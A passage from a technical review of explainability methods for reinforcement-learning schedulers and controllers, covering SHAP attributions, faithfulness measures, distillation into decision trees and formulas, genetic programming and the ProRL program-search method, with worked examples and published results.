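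The explanation software could not use the original network, so Fischer and colleagues rebuilt it, and the copy chose differently from the original in five cases. They did not measure the fidelity of the explanations.

### An industrial cooling system

In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization*, Stobert, Lademann and colleagues (2025) applied Kernel SHAP to a policy for the central cooling system of a metal-processing plant. In simulation, the policy received 36 inputs every two minutes and set 13 controls, including those for cooling towers, pumps and two chillers. Compared with conventional control, it cut energy costs by 29% in the training year and by 15.7% in the following year.

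The detailed analysis examined when the policy started the second chiller on one hot September day. The temperature of the water returning from production had the most influence, and warmer water made the policy less likely to start the chiller. Stobert and colleagues give a plausible explanation for this counterintuitive result. When the returning water is much warmer than the water from the cooling towers, a heat exchanger can remove the heat without the chiller. The policy therefore seems to use the chiller only when the difference is too small for the heat exchanger to be enough. Varying the two temperatures separately in the simulator would test this directly.

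Electricity prices and the weather had little influence that day. Stobert and colleagues conclude that both play a negligible role in the learned policy, but one day is not enough evidence for that. They chose a day from the training period with unusually large savings, and the result might differ in winter or during a sharp rise in prices. The weather also affects the water temperatures, which are themselves inputs, so it could matter even if air temperature has a low attribution.

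They also describe the policy's decisions as consistent with safe operation. The temperature record supports this, since the simulated temperatures stayed within their limits on that day, but the SHAP values add no evidence for it.

### What an attribution leaves out

Two different policies can have the same attributions, so the attributions alone can't show which one a factory is using. Suppose a second policy chooses job A with an average probability of 0.2 when neither feature is known, 0.6 with processing time only, 0.5 with remaining work only and 0.9 with both. Processing time again gets an attribution of 0.4 and remaining work 0.3. In this policy, each feature adds the same amount whether or not the other is known, whereas in the first policy the features reinforce each other and the Shapley formula splits the extra 0.2 equally between them.

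A feature can also affect a decision and still have an attribution of zero. For example, processing time has a Shapley value of zero if it raises the probability by 0.2 when remaining work is unknown and lowers it by 0.2 when remaining work is known.

The choice of background data can change the result even when the policy and the decision stay the same. Suppose the background contains only states where A's next operation takes 3 hours. The average with neither feature known is then already 0.5. Processing time is now credited with zero, because it is the same in every state, and remaining work is credited with 0.4. The first calculation explains why A's probability is higher than in the average state, and the second explains why it is higher than in other states with a 3-hour operation.

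Even an accurate attribution doesn't show that the decision was good. In the two-job shop, the shortest-processing-time rule starts job B, and an attribution would correctly identify processing time as the only reason, but the schedule takes an hour longer than necessary. Beechey and Şimşek distinguish explanations of an agent's behaviour from explanations of its outcomes, which divide up a change in expected total reward. The appliance and cooling studies explain only behaviour.

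### Experiments on faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the policy behaves. Much of the experimental work on faithfulness in reinforcement learning uses video games, where the attributions are saliency maps, images that highlight the most influential pixels.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence for 46 claims about agents' behaviour. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. They then tested similar claims by changing the games the agents played.

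In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A saliency map that highlights a tunnel through the wall suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting became weaker in some positions and stronger in others. The original map may still be right, because the agent may respond to tunnels only in certain places. In that case, the mistake would be to generalise from one map.

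The result in Amidar, a maze game, is stronger evidence against saliency maps. The maps often highlighted the displayed score, so Atrey and colleagues falsified it in four ways. The agent earned less reward, usually because it died early, but the highlighting hardly changed. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered but gave almost no indication of how much each change would reduce the agent's reward. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent but can't explain its behaviour on their own.

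Huber, Limmer and André (2021) ran a more basic check in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and recalculated the saliency maps. A map that stays the same cannot describe what the network has learned. Most of the five methods depended on the learned weights, but one reacted little to changes in the output layer until Huber and colleagues modified the method. The same check would have been useful for the appliance scheduler, because if a randomised network's attributions also matched the planners' hypotheses, the match would not be evidence about the trained policy.

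Defenders of Shapley values can reply that neither of these two studies used them to produce its maps. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) argues that methods based on altered inputs or gradients lack the theoretical guarantees of Shapley values. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared explanation methods on reinforcement learning agents and reported that its own SHAP-based method, TabularSHAP, was competitive with the others. Schedulers also usually take named quantities as input, so nobody has to guess what a group of highlighted pixels represents.

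These replies are partly convincing. The guarantees cover how the formula divides a change in output, but not whether the background data were appropriate or the approximation was accurate. TabularSHAP also explains decision trees trained to imitate the network, not the network itself, so its values can mislead wherever the trees' decisions differ from the network's.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values with the effects of changing 116 internal features of a language model. For a linear model, the correlation was 0.26 for the size of the effects, but −0.05 and not significant for their direction. If the same were true of a scheduler, SHAP might help identify which inputs matter without reliably showing whether a longer wait makes a batch more or less likely to go next.

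### Conflicting measures of faithfulness

Researchers commonly measure an explanation's faithfulness by removing the features it identifies as important. The explanation scores well if the agent then performs much worse, as *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. But Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three established measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

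Two of these measures are easy to compare on a scheduler. Suppose a policy receives a job's due date, its slack (the spare time before the due date) and its processing time. Due date and slack carry nearly the same information. The policy chooses the job with probability 0.9 when it has all three inputs, or processing time and either of the other two. The probability is 0.8 with due date, slack or both, and 0.5 with processing time alone.

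Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations differently. Sufficiency measures how far the probability of the chosen action falls when the policy keeps only the input named in the explanation, and a smaller fall is better. Naming the due date scores better on this measure, with a fall of 0.1 against 0.4 for processing time. Comprehensiveness measures the fall when only the named input is removed, and a larger fall is better. Here processing time scores better, with a fall of 0.1. Removing the due date causes no fall because the policy can use slack instead.

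Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of measure should depend on the explanation's purpose. Comprehensiveness is more relevant when an inspector wants to know whether the policy would work without a certain sensor, while sufficiency is a better test of a manufacturer's claim that two inputs were enough to determine a decision.

Another possible test is whether the attributions add up to the change in output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods designed to produce attributions that add up pass this test trivially. For job A, attributions of 0.1 and 0.6 would pass just as well as 0.4 and 0.3.

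### What an inspector could conclude from SHAP values

Suppose a manufacturer of sterile medicines gives an inspector SHAP values for 1,000 test decisions, and waiting time has the largest average attribution. If the SHAP values are well approximated, the inspector can conclude that waiting time strongly influenced the policy's choices in those states, relative to the background data used to compute the values.

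If the batch number also has a large attribution, this might be because older batches have lower numbers and have usually waited longer. In that case, the policy could fail if the factory changed its numbering.

The inspector could not conclude that the policy always meets the waiting-time limit, because the policy might respond strongly to waiting time in most states and still schedule a rush order ahead of a batch that is about to expire. A small attribution for tank temperature also wouldn't show that the policy doesn't use temperature, because the temperature may have been normal in all 1,000 states.

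To interpret the file, the inspector would need to know which network and which output the values describe, what background data the program used, and how the manufacturer selected the test states. The inspector should also ask for a faithfulness test and the reasons for choosing its measure. Reading every value is unrealistic for a large scheduler, because one 20 × 20 schedule from Learning to Dispatch would produce 320,000 values for the chosen operations alone. An average over those values could hide the few decisions that matter for safety.

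The file is probably most useful for choosing further experiments. If waiting time appears important, testers can take states close to the limit, change the waiting time or add a rush order, and record which batch the policy picks. These results don't depend on SHAP's accuracy, but they too cover only the tested states.

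## Copying a neural policy into a decision tree or a formula

Distillation provides a rule that leads from the inputs to an action, which SHAP values do not. Engineers train a second, simpler policy, usually a decision tree or a short formula, to make the same choices as the network. They can read this copy as an explanation while the network keeps running the factory, or they can replace the network with it.

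### Fitting a tree to a network's choices

The simplest method is to record what the network does in a simulator and fit a tree to the records. CART, a standard algorithm for fitting trees, finds the yes-or-no test that best separates states where the network acted differently. One such test is whether a job has more than 5 hours of work left. CART then repeats the search within each of the two groups the test creates.

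A tree fitted only once often schedules badly. When it picks a different job from the network, the shop can end up in a state that the network never reached, and the records contain no example of what to do there. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, fills these gaps:

1. Run the network in the simulator and record each state and the action it chose.
2. Fit a tree to the records.
3. Run the tree in the simulator and record the states it reaches.
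4. Feed those states to the network and record the action it would have taken in each.
5. Add the new pairs to the earlier records and fit a new tree to all of them.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several times and keep the tree that performs best in separate tests.

The tree and the network can have different inputs. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) copied a network that played the video game Pong from screen images into a tree that used a few named quantities, such as the ball's position and speed. A tree for Learning to Dispatch would also need named inputs, because tests on the network's unnamed vectors would be unreadable. If the network's choice depends on something the engineers left out of the tree's inputs, no tree can copy it exactly, however large.

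### Weighting states by the cost of an error

DAgger treats every disagreement as equally bad, so the tree grows branches for states where the choice hardly matters. Bastani and colleagues' own algorithm, VIPER, gives each state a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the expected total reward from state *s* if the network chooses every action. Q(s, a) is the expected total if action *a* is taken first and the network chooses every action after that. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost by taking the worst action in that state.

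If the network always schedules the two-job shop optimally, the weight is the number of hours that the worst choice adds to the makespan.

| Operations already placed | Makespan after the best choice | Makespan after the worst choice | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 (A's first) | 11 (B's first) | 1 |
| A's first | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A's first and B's first | 10 (A's second) | 12 (B's second) | 2 |
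| B's first | 11 | 11 | 0 |

VIPER draws its training examples in proportion to these weights. If all four states are equally common in the records, the third appears twice as often as the first in the training data. The second and fourth never appear, so the tree needs no branches for them.

Many scheduling networks, including Learning to Dispatch, learn probabilities for actions and have no Q function. For these, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead. In the earlier example, where jobs A and B scored 1.2 and 0.5, the weight is the difference, 0.7. This measures how strongly the network prefers A, but not how many hours a wrong choice would waste.

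Even a true Q function reflects only what the reward measures. If the reward is based on makespan alone, a choice that leaves a reactive batch too long in a warm tank gets no extra weight for the danger. The tree may then be least accurate on the safety decisions that matter most to an inspector.

The weighting makes trees smaller. To reach a perfect score in Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes and DAgger 7,967. But a tree with 769 nodes contains 384 tests, and the tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and scored slightly below the network (4,014 against 4,189). *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are not the best available for their size. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the copy performs poorly if no tree approximates the network well.

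### What Bastani and colleagues proved

Their main theorem limits how much worse a copy can be than the network:

J(copy) ≤ J(network) + Tε + a small remainder

J is the expected total cost, T is the number of decisions, and ε is the average weighted training error. The theorem requires a convex error measure, roughly one with no false minima where training can get stuck. Decision trees don't meet this condition, so the guarantee applies to a more general algorithm, Q-DAgger, but not to VIPER's trees.

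Results about an individual tree come from checking it once it is finished. One 31-node tree plays a simplified Pong, in which a paddle must keep a ball from hitting the bottom of the screen. The tree played perfectly in tests, but a solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position, although Bastani and colleagues could not rule out other failures in it. They found two repairs, adding a test at the top of the tree or slightly lengthening the paddle, and for each they proved in less than five seconds that the tree never loses.

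The proofs for cart-pole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, are more limited. A three-node tree provably keeps the pole up for ten time steps under a linear approximation of the physics. Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the system settles at its target, but neither the network nor the tree copied from it was stable. They obtained a stable tree only by copying a conventional controller instead of a network.

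These results support using trees as policies that engineers can check and repair. They also show that copying can introduce a fault that goes unnoticed because the copy scores well in tests.

### Searching for a formula instead

Symbolic regression looks for a short formula. A program starts with random formulas built from the inputs, constants and operations such as addition and division. It measures how closely each one reproduces the network's recorded outputs, keeps the best, changes parts of them and repeats. A limit on the number of operations keeps the formulas short. (The search can also run without a network to copy, by judging each formula on the schedules it produces.)

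A formula can reproduce a network's scores closely and still choose different jobs. Suppose the network gives job A a score of 1.20 and job B 1.15, while the formula gives them 1.16 and 1.18. The average error is only 0.035, but the formula picks B instead of A. For scheduling, a better measure of error would count how often the formula changes the order of the jobs.

One formula may also be too simple for all conditions. Sharan, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Distillation for Learned TCP Congestion Control*, found this when copying a network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. They divided the traffic conditions into groups, trained a separate network for each and copied each network into its own formula. A program compares current conditions with stored examples and selects the formula for the most similar ones. A reader therefore also needs those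 examples to tell why the program switched formulas.

### A scheduler for supercomputers

Li, Lan and Papka (2024), in *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling*, copied a neural scheduling policy into a decision tree and called the method IRL. Their scheduler decides which waiting job a supercomputer starts next. This differs from manufacturing because each job is a single block of work that occupies many processors at once and does not move between machines.

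The network scores one job at a time from three numbers: the processors requested, the estimated running time and how busy the system is. Li and colleagues used five rounds of DAgger to fit a tree that predicts these scores. To make the tree smaller, they trained it only on "critical states", those with more than three jobs waiting. They reasoned that a shorter queue offers little choice, and that a job that isn't chosen will probably start soon anyway.

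They trained on 10,000 jobs from each of two real workload records, SP2 and DataStar, and tested on 2,500 others. The performance measures were average wait and average slowdown, where slowdown is a job's total time in the system divided by its running time.

| Result | SP2 | DataStar |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and slowdown compared with the network (tree depth 10 or 12) | at most 3% longer | at most 5% longer |
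| Wait and slowdown compared with first come, first served | up to 70% shorter | up to 36% shorter |
| Reduction in tree size from using critical states | up to 34% | up to 48% |
| Performance lost by using critical states (tree depth 10 or 12) | at most 1% | at most 2% |

The tree was therefore nearly as good a scheduler as the network, and it took 0.0003 seconds per choice instead of 0.02. However, it may not have been much simpler. The network has only about 800 parameters, judging by the layer sizes Li and colleagues give, whereas a tree of depth 10 can have up to 1,023 tests. The tree's advantage is that each score depends on at most ten of those tests.

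Queue length would be a poor test of which states are critical in the chemical plant. A single batch waiting in the warm tank is a very short queue, but its wait may be the most dangerous in the plant. Li and colleagues' definition would exclude that state from the training data.

Li and colleagues also used trees to diagnose a badly chosen reward. They trained one network with a reward that included the time jobs had already waited, which they also added as an input. The upper branches of its tree tested mainly waiting time, and the tree behaved much like first come, first served. With a reward based only on running times, the tree favoured short jobs, which suits the goal of low average slowdown. The better reward cut waits and slowdown by up to 66%. Performance figures alone would have shown that the first network was worse, but not that its reliance on waiting time was a likely reason.

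### Factory studies

There is less work on copying factory schedulers, and the main studies rely on simulations. In *Adaptive Order Dispatching based on Reinforcement Learning*, Kuhnle (2020) trained networks to dispatch orders in two scenarios from a real semiconductor manufacturer, where the networks outperformed the existing rules. In *Explainable reinforcement learning in production control of job shop manufacturing system*, Kuhnle, May and colleagues (2022) then combined neural networks with decision trees in a simulated semiconductor system. They report that this approach can turn a learned strategy into understandable heuristics and lets engineers build their own expertise into an improved learning system.

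Their stated aim was to make learned control strategies more plausible. That is useful for finding obvious mistakes, but a tree can look plausible to a production engineer and still disagree with the network. Only measuring its fidelity would show how often the two disagree.

In *Simulation-based generation of heuristics for decision-making in stochastic environments*, Körner, Pasterk and colleagues (2025) built a decision tree to replace the neural network. They simulated a manufacturer that produces on demand and has a job shop attached, with large random variations in production and demand. They trained a network, copied it into a tree with VIPER, and then pruned branches that contributed little. In three scenarios, the resulting rules matched the network and consistently outperformed rules designed by hand.

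Körner and colleagues wrote the hand-made rules themselves, improving them step by step in the simulator to imitate what an expert would do. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the tree would beat an experienced planner. They also chose a problem whose variations come in blocks that people can easily understand. Such patterns probably suit a small tree better than the shifting conflicts of a 20 × 20 job shop.

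Pruning can also bring the two uses of a copy into conflict. Removing a branch that reproduces one of the network's odd choices may improve the schedules but makes the tree a less faithful account of the network.

### What 98% agreement means

Suppose a tree agrees with the network on 98% of decisions. Over a schedule of 300 decisions, they should disagree about 6 times. If the disagreements are independent, the chance of an identical schedule is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. Raising that chance to 50% would require about 99.8% agreement.

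The tree's errors are unlikely to be independent, because one different choice can lead to unfamiliar states where it makes more errors. If the tree copied nine schedules in ten perfectly and disagreed with the neural policy on 60 of the 300 decisions in the tenth, its fidelity would also be 98%. Some disagreements are harmless. In the two-job shop, once A's first operation is scheduled, the next step can be A's second operation or B's first, and both can lead to the same schedule.

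Bastani and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which a copy with higher fidelity to the original policy performs much worse. An agent starts in the middle of a row of states. The best policy goes left and, just before the end of the row, turns down to collect a large reward. A copy that always goes left agrees with this policy everywhere except at the turn but earns nothing, whereas a copy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but finds another reward nearly as large.

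High average fidelity can also hide errors concentrated in dangerous states. If 20 of 1,000 test decisions involve a batch close to its waiting limit, a tree could disagree with the neural policy on all 20 and still have a fidelity of 98%. Engineers should therefore report fidelity separately for such states.

How much fidelity matters depends on how the copy is used. If the network keeps running and people read the tree as an explanation, the explanation is wrong wherever the two disagree. An accident investigator would first have to check whether the tree picks the action the network took. Li and colleagues do not report how often the tree and the network agree, so their results support using the tree as a replacement much better than using it as an explanation.

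If the tree replaces the network, people can read the policy that runs. Differences between the tree and the network then matter only if they make the schedules worse or more dangerous. But the tree is a new policy, so the factory would have to test it separately.

### Persistent failures in simple controllers

Tests of average performance may not be enough to approve a replacement. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) trained a deep network on each of two toy problems: swinging up a pendulum and holding it upright, and doing the same with a pole on a moving cart. They then copied each network into formulas and a much smaller network.

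For the pendulum, symbolic regression alone produced a bad controller, with an average score of −1,061 against −149 for the deep network, where zero is perfect. Cyranka and colleagues then adjusted the constants in their formulas to raise the score directly. This recovered most of the lost performance, but the adjusted formulas are no longer purely copies of the network, so they are weaker evidence of how it decides.

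They next changed the numerical method the simulator uses to calculate motion from one time step to the next, but kept the pendulum and the step length the same.

| Pendulum controller | Average score, original method | Average score, changed method |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |
| Small network, 10 neurons | −157 | −304 |
| Formula published by another group | −150 | −703 |
| First formula by Cyranka and colleagues | −207 | −604 |
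| Second formula by Cyranka and colleagues | −165 | −659 |

The published formula is short enough to print:

torque = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12 ω) / cos θ + 0.27

Here θ is the angle from upright and ω is the speed of rotation. In the original simulator, the formula did as well as the deep network. But Cyranka and colleagues proved that with much shorter time steps, which normally make a simulation more accurate, the pendulum can keep moving forever without settling upright. To make the proofs rigorous, they had the computer track the largest possible rounding error at every step. For one of their own formulas, they proved that a permanent failure of this kind occurs even in the simulator used for training.

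They also searched for the worst starting positions. In the original simulator, the worst run they list for one of their formulas scored −9,870 over 1,000 steps, compared with −426 for the deep network. A pendulum that hung straight down throughout would get the same score as the formula. Both of their formulas in the table give zero torque in that position, because every term contains sin θ or ω, which are zero when the pendulum hangs still. A careful reader could have noticed this weakness from the formula, but would probably not have foreseen the endless motion of the published one.

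Cyranka and colleagues conclude that simpler controllers are less robust. Their averages support this, but the worst cases are more mixed. On the cart problem, when they changed the numerical method and halved the usual time step, the worst run they found for the deep network had a penalty of about 396,000, compared with about 11,000 for the formula. They also proved that the deep network can keep the pole and cart moving in a small, endless cycle. They did not isolate simplicity as the cause of the lower robustness, because the formulas had also been through a separate round of tuning in the original simulator.

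Supporters of readable policies could reply that engineers can repair a failure that they can find and prove, as Bastani and colleagues did with simplified Pong. Cyranka and colleagues' own experience supports this somewhat, because the error bounds grew too wide for them to rigorously calculate the penalties for the deep network's worst runs on the cart problem. But being able to find failures only helps if someone looks for them before the copy goes into use.

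The results also apply to some factory decisions better than others. A policy for the basic job shop cannot get stuck in an endless cycle, because the schedule is complete after a fixed number of decisions. But a policy that sets valves could keep a temperature swinging indefinitely, and in a shop where new jobs keep arriving, a simple rule could leave one job waiting forever. Before replacing a network in either setting, engineers could run the same kind of search on the network and its replacement to find the starting states and order patterns that produce the largest swings or longest waits.

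## Learning a scheduling rule directly as a formula or a program

Researchers can search for a readable formula or program directly by trying candidates in a simulator and keeping those that schedule well. This avoids the errors that come from copying a trained network, and the rule doesn't have to match a network's behavior. But without a network's choices to imitate, the search has to find a good rule among an enormous number of bad ones.

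### Genetic programming

Genetic programming, the oldest of these methods, stores each formula as a tree. The leaves are quantities from the shop, such as an operation's processing time or the amount of work waiting at a machine. The inner nodes are mathematical functions such as addition, multiplication and maximum. Whenever a machine becomes idle, the scheduler calculates the formula for every waiting job and starts the job with the lowest value. A flexible job shop needs a second formula to choose the machine.

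The search starts with a population of random formulas and proceeds in generations:

1. Run every formula in the simulator and record the result, such as the makespan or the average lateness.
2. Copy the best few formulas unchanged into the next generation.
3. Choose parents, often by drawing a few formulas at random and taking the best of them.
4. Replace a random branch of one parent with a random branch of another (crossover).
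5. Make small random changes to some formulas (mutation).
6. Repeat with the new generation.

The table shows an example of crossover in the two-job shop. Here *p* is the processing time of a job's next operation, *q* is the processing time of the operation after that, *n* is the number of operations left and *r* is the hours of work left. The first two rows are the parents. The third is their child, in which the branch *q − r* has replaced *n*.

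| Formula, lowest value first | Job A | Job B | Starts with | Makespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p × n | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 2 = 4 | B | 11 |
| q − r | 6 − 9 = −3 | 1 − 3 = −2 | A | 10 |
| p × (q − r) | 3 × −3 = −9 | 2 × −2 = −4 | A | 10 |

The child formula puts longer operations first, though it can seem to do the opposite because it multiplies by *p* and the lowest value goes first. The bracket is always negative because *r* includes both *p* and *q*, so a longer operation gives a lower value. For a job with two operations left, the formula is −p², which puts the longest operation first.

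Genetic programming scores each formula on the factory's actual objective, so nobody has to design a reward for each decision. Engineers can add a penalty for batches that exceed their permitted wait, although a low average penalty doesn't guarantee that every batch stays within its limit. But the score covers a whole simulated run, so it doesn't show which decisions were bad.

The simulations also take a lot of computing time. For example, testing 500 formulas in each of 50 generations requires 25,000 runs, and Xu and colleagues report that studies of dynamic shops usually simulate about 3,000 or 6,000 jobs. Researchers therefore often use faster approximations to decide which formulas to keep.

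### Formulas that become too long to read

Crossover can replace a small branch with a large one, and the longer formula survives if it schedules just as well. Some of the added branches have no effect. For example, max(*p*, *p* − *n*) always equals *p* because *n* is never negative. Software can remove such branches, but not those that change one decision in a thousand. A binary tree with eight levels can have 128 leaves, and few planners could predict the resulting schedule.

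Developers can limit the depth of the tree or the number of inputs. They can also make the formula's size a second objective alongside schedule quality. The search then returns a series of formulas, from short ones to longer ones that schedule better, so factory staff can see how much each additional term improves performance.

A formula's size is only a rough measure of its readability, as the misleading three-quantity formula above shows. Xu and colleagues also mention measures based on each input's importance and on whether a formula mixes categories of input. They conclude that it is still difficult to explain why an evolved formula combines its parts as it does.

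A grammar can also fix the form of the rule in advance. One example in the survey is "if a quantity passes a threshold, use one rule, otherwise use another", where the search fills in only the quantity, the threshold and the two rules. The result is always easy to trace, but the search cannot find good rules of any other form.

### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Xu and colleagues compared published results for genetic programming and reinforcement learning on three sets of flexible job shops. They selected studies with the same training and test sets and recalculated the gaps on a common basis. Each percentage in the table is one method's average gap.

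| Benchmark set | Genetic programming | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Barnes, 21 instances | 6.5% | 13.8%, 17.9%, 29.0% |
| Brandimarte, 10 instances | 6.2%, 10.6% | 13.2%, 13.6%, 30.0% |
| Dauzère, 18 instances | 6.1% | 8.9%, 11.0%, 15.7% |

Every genetic programming result is better than every reinforcement learning result on the same set. But Xu and colleagues did not rerun the methods, and most of the papers gave no training times, so some methods may have used far more computation than others. The newest network in the comparison dates from 2024.

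For dynamic flexible job shops, the survey uses experiments from *Genetic Programming and Reinforcement Learning on Learning Heuristics for Dynamic Scheduling* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2024), which directly compared a typical genetic programming method with a typical reinforcement learning method. The experiments measured tardiness, which is how long after their due dates jobs finish, in four scenarios with 124 jobs each.

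| Scenario | Genetic programming | Reinforcement learning | Reduction in tardiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 963 | 1,171 | 18% |
| HL | 389 | 617 | 37% |
| LH | 1,857 | 2,134 | 13% |
| LL | 770 | 1,089 | 29% |

The spread of the genetic programming results, presumably a standard deviation, was 1.6 to 4.8 times that of the reinforcement learning results. Even so, a genetic programming result one standard deviation worse than average would have beaten the average reinforcement learning result in all four scenarios.

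The reinforcement learning method also performed more consistently when the amount of training data changed, while genetic programming improved with more data. The 2024 paper therefore recommends reinforcement learning when data are scarce and consistent results matter, and genetic programming when data are plentiful and people need to understand the rule.

These comparisons are good evidence that formulas could compete with the neural schedulers of the time, but weaker evidence that formulas short enough to read could do so, because the published comparison doesn't give the formulas' lengths. A factory that allowed only short formulas might get worse schedules than those reported.

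### ProRL's grammar and inputs

*Scheduling That Speaks* introduced ProRL in May 2026. ProRL uses a grammar to keep its policies readable. In this grammar, a program is either the name of a dispatching rule or an if-else statement whose two branches are themselves programs. The five available rules are first in first out, shortest processing time, most operations remaining, most work remaining and least operations remaining. Each condition tests whether a constant plus a weighted sum of five quantities, called concepts, exceeds zero.

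| Concept | Calculation |
|---|---|
| LD, machine load balance | (largest machine load − smallest) / largest |
| AM, available machine ratio | available machines / all machines |
| AO, available operation ratio | available operations / operations |
| JD, job remaining time balance | (most work left in any job − least) / most |
| ST, shortest operation balance | (longest unscheduled operation − shortest) / longest |

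The three "balance" concepts actually measure imbalance, since they are zero when everything is equal and approach 1 as the differences grow. In the published formula for LD, a machine's load counts only its shortest operation, which may be a misprint.

The developers print one program that ProRL found:

```
if 1.00 + 0.79 LD − 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO − 0.84 JD − 1.84 ST > 0:
    use most work remaining
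else if −1.11 − 0.24 LD + 1.66 AM + 1.35 AO − 1.98 JD + 1.46 ST > 0:
    use least operations remaining
else:
    use shortest processing time
```

Suppose ST is 0.8 and the other four concepts are 0.5. The sum for most work remaining is

1.00 + 0.395 − 0.42 + 0.60 − 0.42 − 1.472 ≈ −0.32

This is below zero, so the program moves on to the sum for least operations remaining:

−1.11 − 0.12 + 0.83 + 0.675 − 0.99 + 1.168 ≈ 0.45

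The program therefore selects least operations remaining, and that rule picks the job with the fewest operations left.

A planner can also calculate what would have changed the choice. With the other concepts still at 0.5, the program would have selected most work remaining if ST were below about 0.63. If ST were still 0.8 but JD were above about 0.73, it would have selected shortest processing time. To find this out for the rule-selecting network of Lassoued and colleagues, a planner would have to rerun it with changed inputs.

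The weights alone can still mislead. Having many available operations may favour most work remaining only slightly, even though AO has a weight of +1.20 in that rule's condition. The published definition leaves unclear whether AO is a share of all the operations in the shop. If it is, AO can't exceed 1/15 in a 15 × 15 shop, because each job has at most one operation ready at a time, and it adds at most 0.08 to the sum. ST is close to 1 whenever one very short and one very long operation remain. The sum can then reach only about 0.03, so the program would almost never select most work remaining until late in the schedule.

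The developers also used ChatGPT-4.1 to explain the program. According to its summary, the most-work-remaining rule applies when, among other things, "resources are balanced". This is at least partly wrong, because LD has a positive weight, so uneven machine loads push the program towards that rule. The developers suggest checking such explanations against the signs of the weights, which is easy because the program is readable.

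### How ProRL searches

ProRL searches for the program's structure and its weights separately. It starts with a random program and makes ten altered versions by replacing a branch with a new one grown from the grammar or by swapping one dispatching rule for another. It then tunes the weights of each version, keeps the best program, old or new, and repeats.

ProRL tunes the weights with Bayesian optimisation, which suits problems where each trial takes a lot of time or computation. It schedules the shop with a few sets of weights and fits a statistical model to the results. For any untried weights, the model predicts the makespan and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. ProRL uses both to pick promising weights to try next, so it also explores weights whose predicted makespan is uncertain. It then updates the model with the new results.

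The search uses only the final makespan and needs no trained network to imitate. The developers limit programs to a depth of 4 because large ones are hard to understand. A program of that depth could still have 15 conditions with six weights each, unless ProRL's separate limit on length rules it out. The published example has two conditions and 12 weights, so it is much easier to read than the largest program the depth limit allows.

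### ProRL's results

The developers compared ProRL with a neural network that used the same five concepts to select from the same five rules. Both had 10,000 practice schedules for each instance. ProRL had the smaller gap at all eight Taillard sizes. On the 15 × 15 instances, its average gap was 9.14%, compared with 16.96% for the network. At 100 × 20, the gaps were 1.02% and 7.06%. As before, gaps at different sizes are not directly comparable.

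Training took an average of 22 minutes for ProRL and 70 for the network, on a server with 128 processor cores. With only 100 practice schedules, ProRL trained in less than a minute and reached gaps of 13.57% at 15 × 15 and 4.19% at 100 × 20, still smaller than the network's.

However, the developers trained and tested each program on the same instance. The results therefore don't show how a program performs on new orders, or in a shop with more jobs or machines. This also gives the programs an unfair advantage in comparisons with networks that schedule new instances without further training.

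Training repeatedly on one shop is a form of search, so part of ProRL's advantage over single dispatching rules could come from the number of attempts. A useful control would choose rules at random 10,000 times and keep the best schedule, but the paper reports only the average result of random choice.

A factory with 22 minutes to schedule one known set of orders could also use an exact solver. With an hour per instance, OR-Tools did far better than ProRL at 15 × 15 but worse at 100 × 20. ProRL's developers reply that a solver returns a schedule without a rule people can inspect and edit. Having such a rule matters most if the factory can reuse it on other orders, which these experiments did not test.

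The comparison with the rule-selecting network is fairer, because both methods were trained on the test instance. But the network received a reward only at the end of each schedule, which the developers note makes learning difficult. The step-by-step reward from Learning to Dispatch might have helped.

### ProRL's error bound

*Scheduling That Speaks* also proves a limit on how much performance a program can lose through its simple form:

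|V*(s) − Vᵖ(s)| ≤ [(L_V + L_Q) / (1 − γ)] × cᵈ

V*(s) is the expected total reward from state *s* under the best possible policy, and Vᵖ(s) is the expected total reward from *s* under the best program of depth *d*. The discount factor γ sets the weight given to later rewards.

The proof assumes that every condition splits its region of states into two parts, each at most *c* times as large as the region, where *c* is less than 1. It also assumes that the value of a state, and of each action in it, changes gradually as the state changes, with maximum rates L_V and L_Q respectively. Under these assumptions, deeper programs divide the states into smaller regions, so using one rule per region loses less.

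The bound probably shrinks slowly in practice. In the proof, a region's size is its diameter, the greatest distance between two points in it. With five concepts between 0 and 1, the initial diameter is √5, or about 2.24. Halving the region across one concept reduces the diameter only to 2.06, and four such cuts, each across a different concept, reduce it to 1.41. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100 if γ is 0.99, and it is infinite if later rewards count in full, as they do when only the makespan matters.

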